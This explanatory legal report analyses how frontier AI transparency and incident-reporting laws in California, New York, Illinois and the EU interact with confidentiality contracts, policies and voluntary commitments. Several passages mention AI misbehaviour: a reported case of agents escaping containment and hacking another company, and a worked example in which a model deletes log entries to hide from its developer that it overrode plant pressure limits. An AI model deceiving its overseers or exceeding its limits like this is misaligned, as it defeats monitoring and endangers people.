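# When AI transparency and audit laws conflict with contracts, company policies and voluntary commitments

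## The laws, contracts and promises that bind an AI developer

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to government. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire independent auditors. The same companies sign confidentiality agreements with partners and testers, write rules for their own staff, and make public promises about safety. They can usually meet all of these obligations, but sometimes a law requires a company to disclose information that a contract or policy requires it to keep confidential, and someone has to work out which obligation governs.

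Suppose a California developer hires a biotechnology company to test whether a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen. Their contract forbids either side to reveal the results without the other's written consent. The model is now ready for release. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI models, requires a large developer to publish, no later than the release itself, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The biotechnology company refuses its consent. If the developer publishes the summary, it breaks the contract; if it releases the model without one, it breaks the law. (It could also hold the model back, which would satisfy both obligations at the price of the release.)

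SB 53 lets a developer redact information before publication where necessary to protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets", the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer could probably redact details of a pathogen protocol on public safety grounds, but not a test result that is merely embarrassing. The list does not mention a partner's trade secrets.

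### Four sources of obligation

A statute binds a developer whether or not the developer agreed to it. Public authorities enforce it, usually with fines. Only the legislature can rewrite it, although it may let a regulator fill in the details. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act, gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to make rules and invites it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. A confidentiality agreement signed in 2026 may therefore conflict with a disclosure duty that did not exist at the time.

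A contract binds only the parties who made it, and ordinarily only they can enforce it. A developer cannot change the terms alone, and if it breaks them it may owe damages, face a court order against further disclosure, or lose the partner. Relevant contracts include confidentiality agreements with customers and data suppliers, employment and severance agreements, agreements with governments, and the terms on which outside evaluators test a model. Many confidentiality agreements contain a compelled-disclosure exception, which lets a party reveal confidential information when the law requires it. If the exception is broad enough to cover what a transparency or audit law requires, the contract and the law do not conflict.

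An internal policy is a rule the company makes for itself, such as a ban on discussing unreleased models outside a project team. The company enforces it through discipline and can amend it at any time. Outsiders generally have no claim if the company ignores it. The notable exception is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state laws penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

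A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety or disclosure that a company makes, alone or with others, without a statute requiring it. The company can usually withdraw it by saying so, and the ordinary consequence of breaking it is reputational damage. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best-known current example. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing is optional but has some legal value. According to a European Commission announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, signatories who adhere to the Code will have a reduced burden and more legal certainty.

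An obligation can also move between these categories. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law made the frameworks compulsory, and these developers must now publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

### What the statutes require

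The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training one. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

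The EU's AI Act is broader, covering every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a versatile model that many other products can run on. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Commission's announcement says applies above 10^25 training operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so a model can fall under the EU's stricter tier without being covered by any of the three state laws.

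| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Main public documents | Framework; transparency report at release | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
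| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for systemic-risk models |
| Other information for regulators | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly | Same, plus disclosure statement | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; notice of systemic-risk models |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Yearly | None; the AI Office can evaluate models |
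| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. That description fits their content, since long passages match word for word, but their reporting deadlines differ enough to affect whether a developer can also honor a contract. If a contract obliges a developer to give a partner ten days' notice before disclosing anything about their joint work, the developer can give that notice and still meet California's 15-day limit for reporting a critical safety incident, but not the 72-hour limit in New York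 and Illinois. All three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's enrolled text, postpones the framework and the yearly audit to 2028. It does not postpone incident reporting or the disclosure statement, which identifies a large frontier developer's owners, offices and contacts. From January 1, 2027, both New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, and each can charge $1,000 for every day the statement is missing.

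Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty provisions of all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that fails to report a critical safety incident because of a confidentiality agreement still breaks the law, but it does not face the million-dollar penalty.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and sets no higher rate for repeat offenders. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the same figure from the codified statute. Penalties for several violations could add up to more than $1 million. Many published summaries get the penalty wrong; the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, gives the maximum as US$10 million for repeated violations. Older accounts also mention an audit requirement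 starting in 2030. The Legislature dropped that requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. California has since passed SB 813, but Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessment, so a California developer still has no general duty under state law to submit to an audit.

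These penalties are small compared with what a partner might claim for a leaked secret, so a developer that considered only cost might prefer to pay California and keep its contract. Paying would not release it from the legal duty, though, and which obligation costs more to breach does not determine which takes priority in law. The EU's fines are much larger. A provider with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

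### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted in June 2026, kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. It postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

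The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that is almost certainly too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had received them. One set of requests dealt with safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

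Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, Mondaq distinguishes a simple request, which the recipient may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision. Requests to model providers fall under a separate provision, Article 91 of the Act, so the word "simple" does not necessarily mean that a provider may decline. The distinction matters to anyone holding a partner's secrets, because a contract's compelled-disclosure exception normally covers what the law requires a company to hand over, but may well not cover what it volunteers.

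### Public, regulator and auditor

Whether a duty to disclose conflicts with a contract can depend on who receives the information, because a contract may permit disclosure to one recipient and forbid it to another. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Under this arrangement, companies disclose some information to the public and some only to officials.

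Publication is the hardest kind of disclosure to reconcile with a promise of secrecy, because it cannot be undone. The state laws also give developers more control over the content of what they publish than over any other disclosure. The laws require summaries of risk assessments and permit redactions. A developer that redacts must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

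The redaction clauses apply to documents that a developer publishes, and on their face they do not extend to incident reports sent to the state. Those reports are protected instead by limits on what officials may do with them. California exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from its public records law, and allows only staff with a specific need to know to see the internal-use summaries. (The United States Studies Centre's summary also wrongly states that authorities must disclose incidents to the public after receiving them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information.) A developer would be free to make these filings under a contract that forbids only publication, but not under one that forbids disclosure to any third party.

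Officials can share even confidential filings. California lets them pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies and other state bodies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. In New York, the office "may consider, at its discretion" the same risk. A partner worried about its information would have reason to prefer California's wording.

An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard. Under the Illinois law, the auditor is a private firm, so a contract that allows disclosure to "government authorities" does not clearly allow disclosure to the auditor. Yet the auditor will see more than the public and, ordinarily, more than the state. The Act entitles it to unredacted versions of the developer's published materials, while the developer sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report. A partner that has agreed to confidential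 filings with a regulator may therefore not have agreed to any disclosure to the auditor.

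## What counts as a conflict, and how overlapping duties are read together

A developer faces a true conflict when obeying one obligation makes it impossible to obey another. The developer can test for one by listing every action that would satisfy the first obligation and every action that would satisfy the second. If the two lists share an action that the developer can take on its own, there is no true conflict, however expensive or unwelcome that action may be.

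The words "on its own" matter because many contracts allow disclosure with the partner's consent. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). State law required the makers of a generic drug to strengthen its warning label, but federal rules stopped them from changing the label themselves. The Court held that they could not comply with both laws, even though they could have asked the federal regulator for help. The case was about federal law displacing state law, so it does not bind a court reading a contract, but its reasoning still fits. A developer should ask its partner for consent, but if the partner refuses, the consent clause does not enable the developer to meet both obligations.

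### Differences that are not conflicts

Two duties that differ only in strictness do not conflict, because a developer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. Lawyers often describe the state AI laws as inconsistent. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write of an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour limit part of "a marked departure" from California's law. Both descriptions are fair, but neither identifies a conflict.

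In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court found that it was not impossible for Florida growers to comply with both federal and California rules on avocados. Federal rules let them pick their fruit according to date, size and weight, while California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil. The growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

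Where the frontier AI statutes differ, a developer can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest requirement. California requires a large developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" a list of risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois requires the summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable. New York requires a new disclosure statement every two years and Illinois requires one every year, and both require earlier renewal if the facts change. A developer can write one detailed framework, publish the report summaries in a machine-readable format and renew both statements annually. A difference in strictness becomes a conflict only when one rule's minimum exceeds the other's maximum, as when a contract requires ten days of silence and a law requires a report within three days.

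Some apparent differences between laws come from reading an outdated text. Levi and colleagues report that New York's law sets a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The final version, New York State Senate Bill S. 8828, uses California's figure of more than 50 people and sets no minimum cost. A developer relying on the older figures might conclude that Illinois required it to report an incident and New York did not.

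A duty can also overlap with a rule that only permits an action. Under California's SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. Illinois's law contains the same sentence, and New York's has no equivalent. A developer that has promised a customer not to disclose an incident with one of these smaller models can therefore keep its promise without breaking any of the three laws.

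A permission can sometimes override a conflicting rule. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), a federal statute allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance, but Florida law forbade it. A bank could have obeyed both laws by selling no insurance. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the federal statute displaced Florida's ban, because Congress had meant banks to be able to use the permission. A developer could make a similar argument about California's encouragement to report, but the words "not required" are weak support for the claim that the Legislature meant to override private agreements.

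An obligation that is burdensome but possible to meet does not create a true conflict either. A 72-hour deadline may require a company to keep lawyers and engineers on call over a weekend, and separate filings in three states take more work than one. Such burdens are reasons to lobby for a different law or negotiate a different contract.

The burden is harder to dismiss when the only way to comply with both obligations is to give up the activity. The developer whose biotechnology partner refused to let it publish test results could have held its model back. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a drug maker could comply with incompatible federal and state duties by no longer selling the drug. By that reasoning, the developer faces a true conflict. The partner could reasonably answer that the developer chose both to sign the contract and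 to release the model, and that nobody forced it to do either by a particular date. The stricter reading of "impossible" favors the partner, and *Bartlett*, which also concerned federal and state law, does not settle the matter. Incident reporting avoids this difficulty because, once an incident has happened, the developer can no longer escape the duty by holding back a model.

### How a court would read the texts

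Courts have several rules for deciding what overlapping texts require. They do not apply these rules in a fixed order, but they ordinarily start with the wording of the texts and use the rules for choosing between provisions only if a conflict remains.

**Plain text.** A court gives words their ordinary meaning unless the text defines them. This applies to statutes and contracts alike, and it can remove a supposed duty altogether. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident makes that result easy to understand. It covers four kinds of event:

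- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

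A serious intrusion into another company's computers may fit none of these four categories. If the law does not require a report, a contract that forbids one does not conflict with it. New York and Illinois use the same categories, so the same facts should usually lead to the same answer there.

If two provisions seem to conflict, a court looks for a reading that gives effect to both. California's Code of Civil Procedure directs judges to do this for both statutes and private documents. Under the state's Civil Code, judges also prefer an interpretation that makes a contract lawful, if the parties' intention allows it. For example, if a clause forbids disclosure to "outside parties", one side might be able to argue that the parties meant competitors and journalists, not a public safety agency. That argument isn't available if the clause forbids disclosure to "any person, including any government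 body".

When two provisions cannot both operate, **the more specific one normally prevails over the more general one**. The rule applies only once that conflict is established. SB 53 makes the duty to report within 15 days "subject to" the separate paragraph on urgent disclosure within 24 hours. A developer can easily do both, so a court would have no reason to treat the 24-hour disclosure as replacing the 15-day report. New York's law has the same structure, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state's official page treats the urgent notice as an addition to the regular report.

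If two laws from the same legislature cannot be reconciled, the newer one prevails. Courts are reluctant to find that a legislature repealed a law without saying so, but legislatures can avoid the problem by repealing the old law expressly, as New York did when it replaced the original RAISE Act.

**An express exception may imply that there are no others.** When a legislature lists exceptions, a court may infer that it meant to leave everything else covered. SB 53 yields to certain contracts with federal government entities, which suggests that it does not yield to private ones. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as the public Empire AI consortium and its associated institute, but does not mention contracts. This is only an inference, and a court can draw it only where the statute lists exceptions. Illinois has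 no list of exempt organizations or contracts, so a developer there must rely on the simpler point that the duty to report has no exception for confidentiality agreements.

The last three rules help reconcile provisions written by the same author. They can also work inside a contract, because the same parties wrote all of it. A specific clause on security incidents will normally override a general confidentiality clause, and a later amendment will normally override the original agreement. The inference from exceptions can hurt a developer. If a contract lets the developer share information with lawyers and insurers, the partner can argue that the parties deliberately left out regulators.

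None of the three settles a dispute between a statute and a contract. A developer cannot override SB 53 by signing a more specific confidentiality clause, or by signing one after the law took effect, because private parties cannot amend a statute. New York's 2026 law does not repeal California's 2025 law either, because neither legislature can repeal the other's laws. When texts come from different authors, interpretation can show whether they conflict, but other rules must determine which obligation prevails.

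### Cumulative-duties clauses

All three state laws contain a clause on how their duties relate to duties from other sources. California's is in section 5 of SB 53, which the Legislature enacted but did not add to the state's codes, so readers who check only the Business and Professions Code will not find it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole bill.

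Under Section 5(b), the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." Under Section 5(c), the Act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", "shall not be construed to relieve any party from" those other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

The liberal construction clause helps when the statute's words have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident, but its findings describe timely reporting as essential, so a court should prefer a reading that does not let a developer delay discovery by putting off a meeting. The clause does not allow a court to impose a duty where the statute says "encouraged, but not required".

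Under the cumulative-duties clause, a developer that has reported an incident to California cannot treat that report as satisfying a privacy law, a securities law or New York's RAISE Act. The developer still has to comply with each of those laws.

It is less clear whether the clause also preserves contracts. A partner could argue that courts enforce contracts, so a contractual duty is a duty "under other law", and that damages for breach are among the "remedies under existing law". The developer could reply that the parties imposed the duty on themselves and the law merely enforces it. The developer has the better reading of "imposed under other law", but the reference to rights and remedies gives the partner a respectable argument. Even if the partner is right, the clause only leaves its contract in place. It does not excuse the developer from reporting, because a duty that is cumulative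 with others applies alongside them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative duties | Section 5(c) | Section 1424, nearly identical | Section 30, same wording |
| Liberal construction | Section 5(b) | No clause | No clause |
| Territorial scope | No separate section | Section 1425: models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No separate section |
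| Exempt organizations or contracts | Certain contracts with federal entities | Section 1426: academic research at accredited colleges and universities; Empire AI | None listed |

The absence of a liberal-construction clause probably matters little in Illinois, where a general statute on interpretation already requires courts to read laws liberally to carry out the legislature's intent. New York's scope section matters more, because it is based on where a company develops, deploys or operates the *model* and doesn't mention where the incident took place. If a model on sale in New York causes an incident at a factory in Ohio, the developer should therefore assume that it must report the incident to New York.

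The legislatures also planned for overlap with federal law. Each state's law allows a federal incident-reporting regime to be designated as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and the Illinois text would accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits. No state accepts a report filed with another state in place of its own, so a developer without a federal alternative must file in all three.

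### A worked example from March 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer offers a model in California, New York and Illinois. One customer, a chemical manufacturer, uses the model to help run a plant near a town. Their contract bars the developer from telling anyone outside the two companies about an incident at the plant for ten days after either company first detects it, so that the customer can investigate. The contract makes no exception for disclosures required by law.

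At 9:00 on Monday, March 1, the developer's monitoring software flags missing entries in the model's activity log. Engineers suspect a software fault. By 15:00 on Tuesday they find that the model deleted the entries to hide from the developer that it had been overriding pressure limits. Nobody was testing it for deception. At 10:00 on Wednesday they discover that one override is still active and that people near the plant are in immediate danger. At 11:00 on Thursday the developer's safety committee classifies the event as a critical safety incident.

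The event falls into the fourth category of the definition, which requires the model to have deceived the developer but does not require anyone to have been hurt. This category would not apply if the model had hidden its actions only from the customer.

| Obligation | What starts the clock | Start in the example | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent disclosure, all three states | Discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Wednesday, March 3, 10:00 | By Thursday, March 4, 10:00 | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
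| New York report | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Tuesday, March 2, 15:00 | By Friday, March 5, 15:00 | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois report | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Tuesday, March 2, 15:00 | By Friday, March 5, 15:00 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| California report | Discovering the incident | Tuesday, March 2 | By Wednesday, March 17 | Office of Emergency Services |
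| Customer contract | First detection by either company | Monday, March 1, 9:00 | Silence until Thursday, March 11, 9:00 | Nobody outside the two companies |

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the codified text, gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The developer might argue that it can choose between these triggers and count from the committee's decision on Thursday, which would give it until Sunday. But the reasonable-belief trigger would then be almost useless, since a company could always wait for its committee. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* likewise advises developers to assess the trigger while they investigate rather than assume they can wait for final confirmation. The argument would gain the developer nothing here anyway, because Illinois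 has only the reasonable-belief trigger and its report is due on Friday under any reading.

Under the enacted text of SB 53, California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident, although an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as running from the incident itself. The difference is large when a model is good at hiding what it does. If the deletions had begun in January, a deadline counted from the incident would have passed before anyone knew about them. A developer might argue that it discovered the incident only when its own committee classified it on Thursday, which would move the deadline to March 19. Because SB 53 is to be read liberally, Tuesday is the safer date to count from.

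The 24-hour rule requires disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident "and as required by law". A court would probably not read that last phrase as limiting the rule to cases where another law already demands disclosure, because the rule would then add nothing to existing law.

The developer can meet every statutory deadline by calling the emergency services on Wednesday and sending its reports to New York, Illinois and California by Friday afternoon. California's 15 days are a maximum, so the developer can file early, and none of the three laws forbids it to tell another state. All three laws allow an amended report if the engineers learn more the following week.

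The developer can meet every obligation except the contract. The contract conflicts with the urgent disclosure and the New York and Illinois reports, which are all due before March 11, but not with the California report, which the developer could file at any time between March 11 and March 17. If the same incident had happened in 2026, before the New York and Illinois laws took effect, and had posed no imminent danger to life, the developer could have kept its promise to the customer and still reported on time.

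The conflict would shrink or disappear if the contract were narrower. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. None of these items expressly includes the customer's name, so a clause that protected only the customer's identity would probably leave the developer free to report. A broad exception for compelled disclosure would remove the conflict.

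As written, the clause forces the developer to break either the contract or the law, unless a court would refuse to enforce the clause against a required report. The contract still governs everything the statutes leave optional. No frontier AI statute requires the developer to brief journalists or its other customers, so it can keep its promise not to do so until March 11. The contract may also block an amended report until then, because the three laws permit amendments but do not require them. A developer that expects ten days of silence should therefore put the important facts in the first report.

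## Which prevails when the statute does not mention contracts

Suppose the developer in the chemical plant example calls the emergency services on Wednesday, as the 24-hour rule requires, and the manufacturer sues it in a California court for breaking the ten-day silence clause. SB 53 has a rule for contracts with the federal government and rules for contracts with certain employees, but none for an ordinary commercial contract. The court would therefore apply general contract law, and the developer would very probably win. Its argument would run as follows:

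1. SB 53 requires the developer to disclose the danger, and the developer owes this duty to the public.
2. The contract forbids the developer to perform the duty.
3. Two private companies cannot release each other from a duty that one of them owes to the public.
4. The silence clause is therefore unenforceable to the extent that it forbids the required disclosure.

The argument is sound for a call to emergency services but weaker for some other disclosures. A developer that wins in court may still lose the partner.

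### Duties that private parties cannot waive

Section 3513 of California's Civil Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*) lets people waive a law that exists solely for their benefit, but they cannot use a contract to set aside "a law established for a public reason". SB 53's findings give public safety as the reason for incident reporting, so the two companies' agreement to stay silent does not remove the duty to report.

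Other parts of SB 53 benefit the developer. For example, a developer may redact its own trade secrets but does not have to. It could also promise a partner to make every redaction the law allows, because it would still meet the law's requirements.

American judges also often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published by the American Law Institute, although it is not legislation. Under section 178, which the California Court of Appeal set out in *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a term is unenforceable if legislation provides so, or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing the term. The section lists seven factors to weigh, which the table applies to the chemical plant contract, assuming that the parties signed it in late 2026.

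| Factor in section 178 | The ten-day silence clause |
|---|---|
| *For enforcement:* justified expectations | Weak, because the 24-hour rule was already law |
| Any forfeiture if the court refuses | None; the manufacturer keeps the use of the model |
| Any special public interest in enforcing the term | Little; a quiet investigation has some value, but not while people are in danger |
| *Against enforcement:* strength of the policy | Strong; the Legislature made disclosure compulsory and set a deadline |
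| Likelihood that refusal will further the policy | High; developers will report more readily if partners cannot sue them for it |
| Seriousness of any misconduct, and whether it was deliberate | Low; neither company planned to hide wrongdoing |
| Connection between the misconduct and the term | Slight, for the same reason |

The word "clearly" favors the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court warned in 1895, in a passage that the *Cariveau* court repeated, that judges should not strike down a contract for violating public policy unless the violation is "entirely plain". A partner can use that passage when a developer relies only on a statute's general purpose, but it is much less useful against an explicit duty. Section 1667 of the Civil Code treats a contract as unlawful if it is contrary to an express provision of law or to the policy of a law. A clause that forbids a call required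 by the 24-hour rule is contrary to an express provision, so the court might not need to weigh competing interests.

### Promises not to talk to a regulator

The best-known American case on such promises is the First Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc* (1996). The Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, was investigating three charges of sexual harassment at Astra. The company had signed at least eleven settlements in which employees promised not to file charges with the agency or help others who did. One former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but could not disclose it because of her settlement. When the EEOC contacted 90 employees, only 26 replied, although the court noted that nobody had proved why.

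The court weighed the harm to investigations against the value of encouraging settlements, and held that the promises not to assist the EEOC were void. It reasoned that an employee's right to communicate with the agency protects the public, so an employer cannot buy it. The court rejected Astra's argument that the EEOC could subpoena the witnesses, because forcing the agency to use subpoenas would make investigations slower and more expensive. Under the ruling, employees could both answer the agency's questions and volunteer information.

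The court did not decide whether employees could validly promise not to file their own charges. It called the question close and saw no need to answer it because the EEOC already had three charges to investigate. National Law Review notes that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 1987 that a waiver of the right to file a charge was void.

*Cariveau* is closer to an AI developer's situation, because one party to the contract had a duty to report what the contract kept secret. Marion Hixon, a securities agent, had persuaded a customer, Loralynn Halferty, to invest in real estate partnerships that Hixon controlled. When Halferty asked for the money back, Hixon agreed to repay it with interest if Halferty kept the matter secret, including from any "administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency". Halferty complained to Hixon's employer anyway, and Hixon sued.

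The court refused to enforce the secrecy clause. Industry rules, which rested on a federal statute, required Hixon to tell the employer about outside dealings, and the clause helped Hixon avoid doing so. The clause allowed disclosure under a subpoena, but only by a party who had not prompted the inquiry, and this narrow exception did not make the clause enforceable. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Philippine Export v. Chuidian* (1990), in which the parties had agreed to keep a settlement private but had not agreed to withhold evidence or violate a duty to disclose.

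In *Astra* and *Cariveau*, the party trying to enforce silence was also the one suspected of wrongdoing. A chemical manufacturer or biotechnology partner may have done nothing wrong, so a court would have less reason to distrust its contract. But Astra's employees had only a right to speak, while the developer has a legal duty to disclose and faces a penalty if it doesn't. That duty should count for more than the other party's innocence, at least where the statute is specific about what the developer must disclose.

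### Facts that the statute does not require

The statute is often less specific than that. The "summaries" in a transparency report do not have to name the evaluator, print the test protocol or reproduce individual scores. If the developer in the biotechnology example publishes these details anyway, it cannot claim that the law required it to, and the partner can sue over them.

SB 53 also limits how much the developer can omit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the model gave expert-level help with a pathogen in one test out of twenty, a summary that reported only the nineteen reassuring results to satisfy the partner would probably be misleading. The developer has to disclose the substance of the twentieth result, but it can withhold the name of the pathogen and the steps of the protocol.

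*Astra* gives a developer limited support for telling a regulator slightly more than the minimum, since the court allowed employees to volunteer information. The court was protecting witnesses in an investigation of possible violations, and a company that hands over a partner's secrets unasked is in a different position. The ruling also covered only communication with the EEOC, so it does not help a developer that volunteers information to the public.

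### What the partner can still do

If a court refuses to enforce the silence clause, the manufacturer cannot recover damages for the required disclosure, but it can still stop doing business with the developer. If the contract lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, SB 53 does not require the manufacturer to stay, because the Act protects employees, not companies, from retaliation.

A clause that allows termination *because* the developer reported an incident is harder to judge. The developer could quote the First Circuit's warning about "any agreement that materially interferes with communication" between an employee and the EEOC, and argue that the threat of losing a large customer interferes as much as the threat of a lawsuit. The manufacturer could reply that it is only choosing its suppliers. A court would probably be more willing to let the manufacturer terminate the contract than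 to award it damages.

Some contracts set a fixed sum for any breach of confidentiality. A developer would not owe that sum for a disclosure that the law requires, because the payment would punish it for obeying the law. Adding a clause in which the developer waives the right to object would not help the partner. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* (2014) describes a borrower who had waived the right to contest a fixed-damages clause and then missed a payment. The lender obtained a judgment for $58,829.35, of which $58,101.85 was "punitive damages". The trial court held that this was an unlawful penalty despite the waiver.

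A partner might also ask for its money back. According to the textbook *Chapter 12 Legality*, courts sometimes allow this when a party was excusably ignorant that a promise violated public policy, was less at fault than the other side, or would otherwise suffer a disproportionate loss. A manufacturer that paid an extra $500,000 for the silence clause could try to recover that money. If it signed the contract after SB 53 became law, ignorance would be a poor argument, and it would do better to argue that the loss is disproportionate.

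This analysis assumes that a judge hears the dispute, but many commercial contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose mistakes courts rarely correct. Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrators Award* describes a case in which a California court set aside an award after finding that a confidentiality agreement defined confidential information so broadly that it violated the worker's statutory right to pursue lawful employment. The court relied on an exception for awards that conflict with statutory rights and public policy. A developer could invoke the same exception, but Littler's title suggests that doing so rarely succeeds.

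### Whether the rest of the contract survives

A court that strikes out an unlawful term usually keeps the rest of the contract, which is called severance. California's Civil Code provides for severance when a contract has both lawful and unlawful purposes. In *Astra*, the settlements themselves stayed in force, and in *Cariveau* the court noted that its decision did not affect the agreement to repay Halferty.

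A court can also enforce only part of a clause. The judges in *Astra* stopped the company from using its confidentiality terms against employees who spoke to the EEOC, but did not strike out those terms for other purposes. The chemical manufacturer could likewise still enforce its clause to keep the developer from talking to competitors and the press.

Courts will not sever an unlawful promise that is a central part of the bargain. In the California Court of Appeal's *Allen v. Jordanos' Inc* (1975), a worker accused of theft alleged that his employer had agreed to treat his departure as a layoff, let him collect unemployment benefits and keep quiet about the accusation. He sued for breach of contract when the employer told the state benefits agency and others about it. State law made it a crime to deliberately withhold information to help someone obtain benefits they were not entitled to.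 The court held that there was no contract at all because the employer's silence was a "major and substantial" part of what the worker was to receive.

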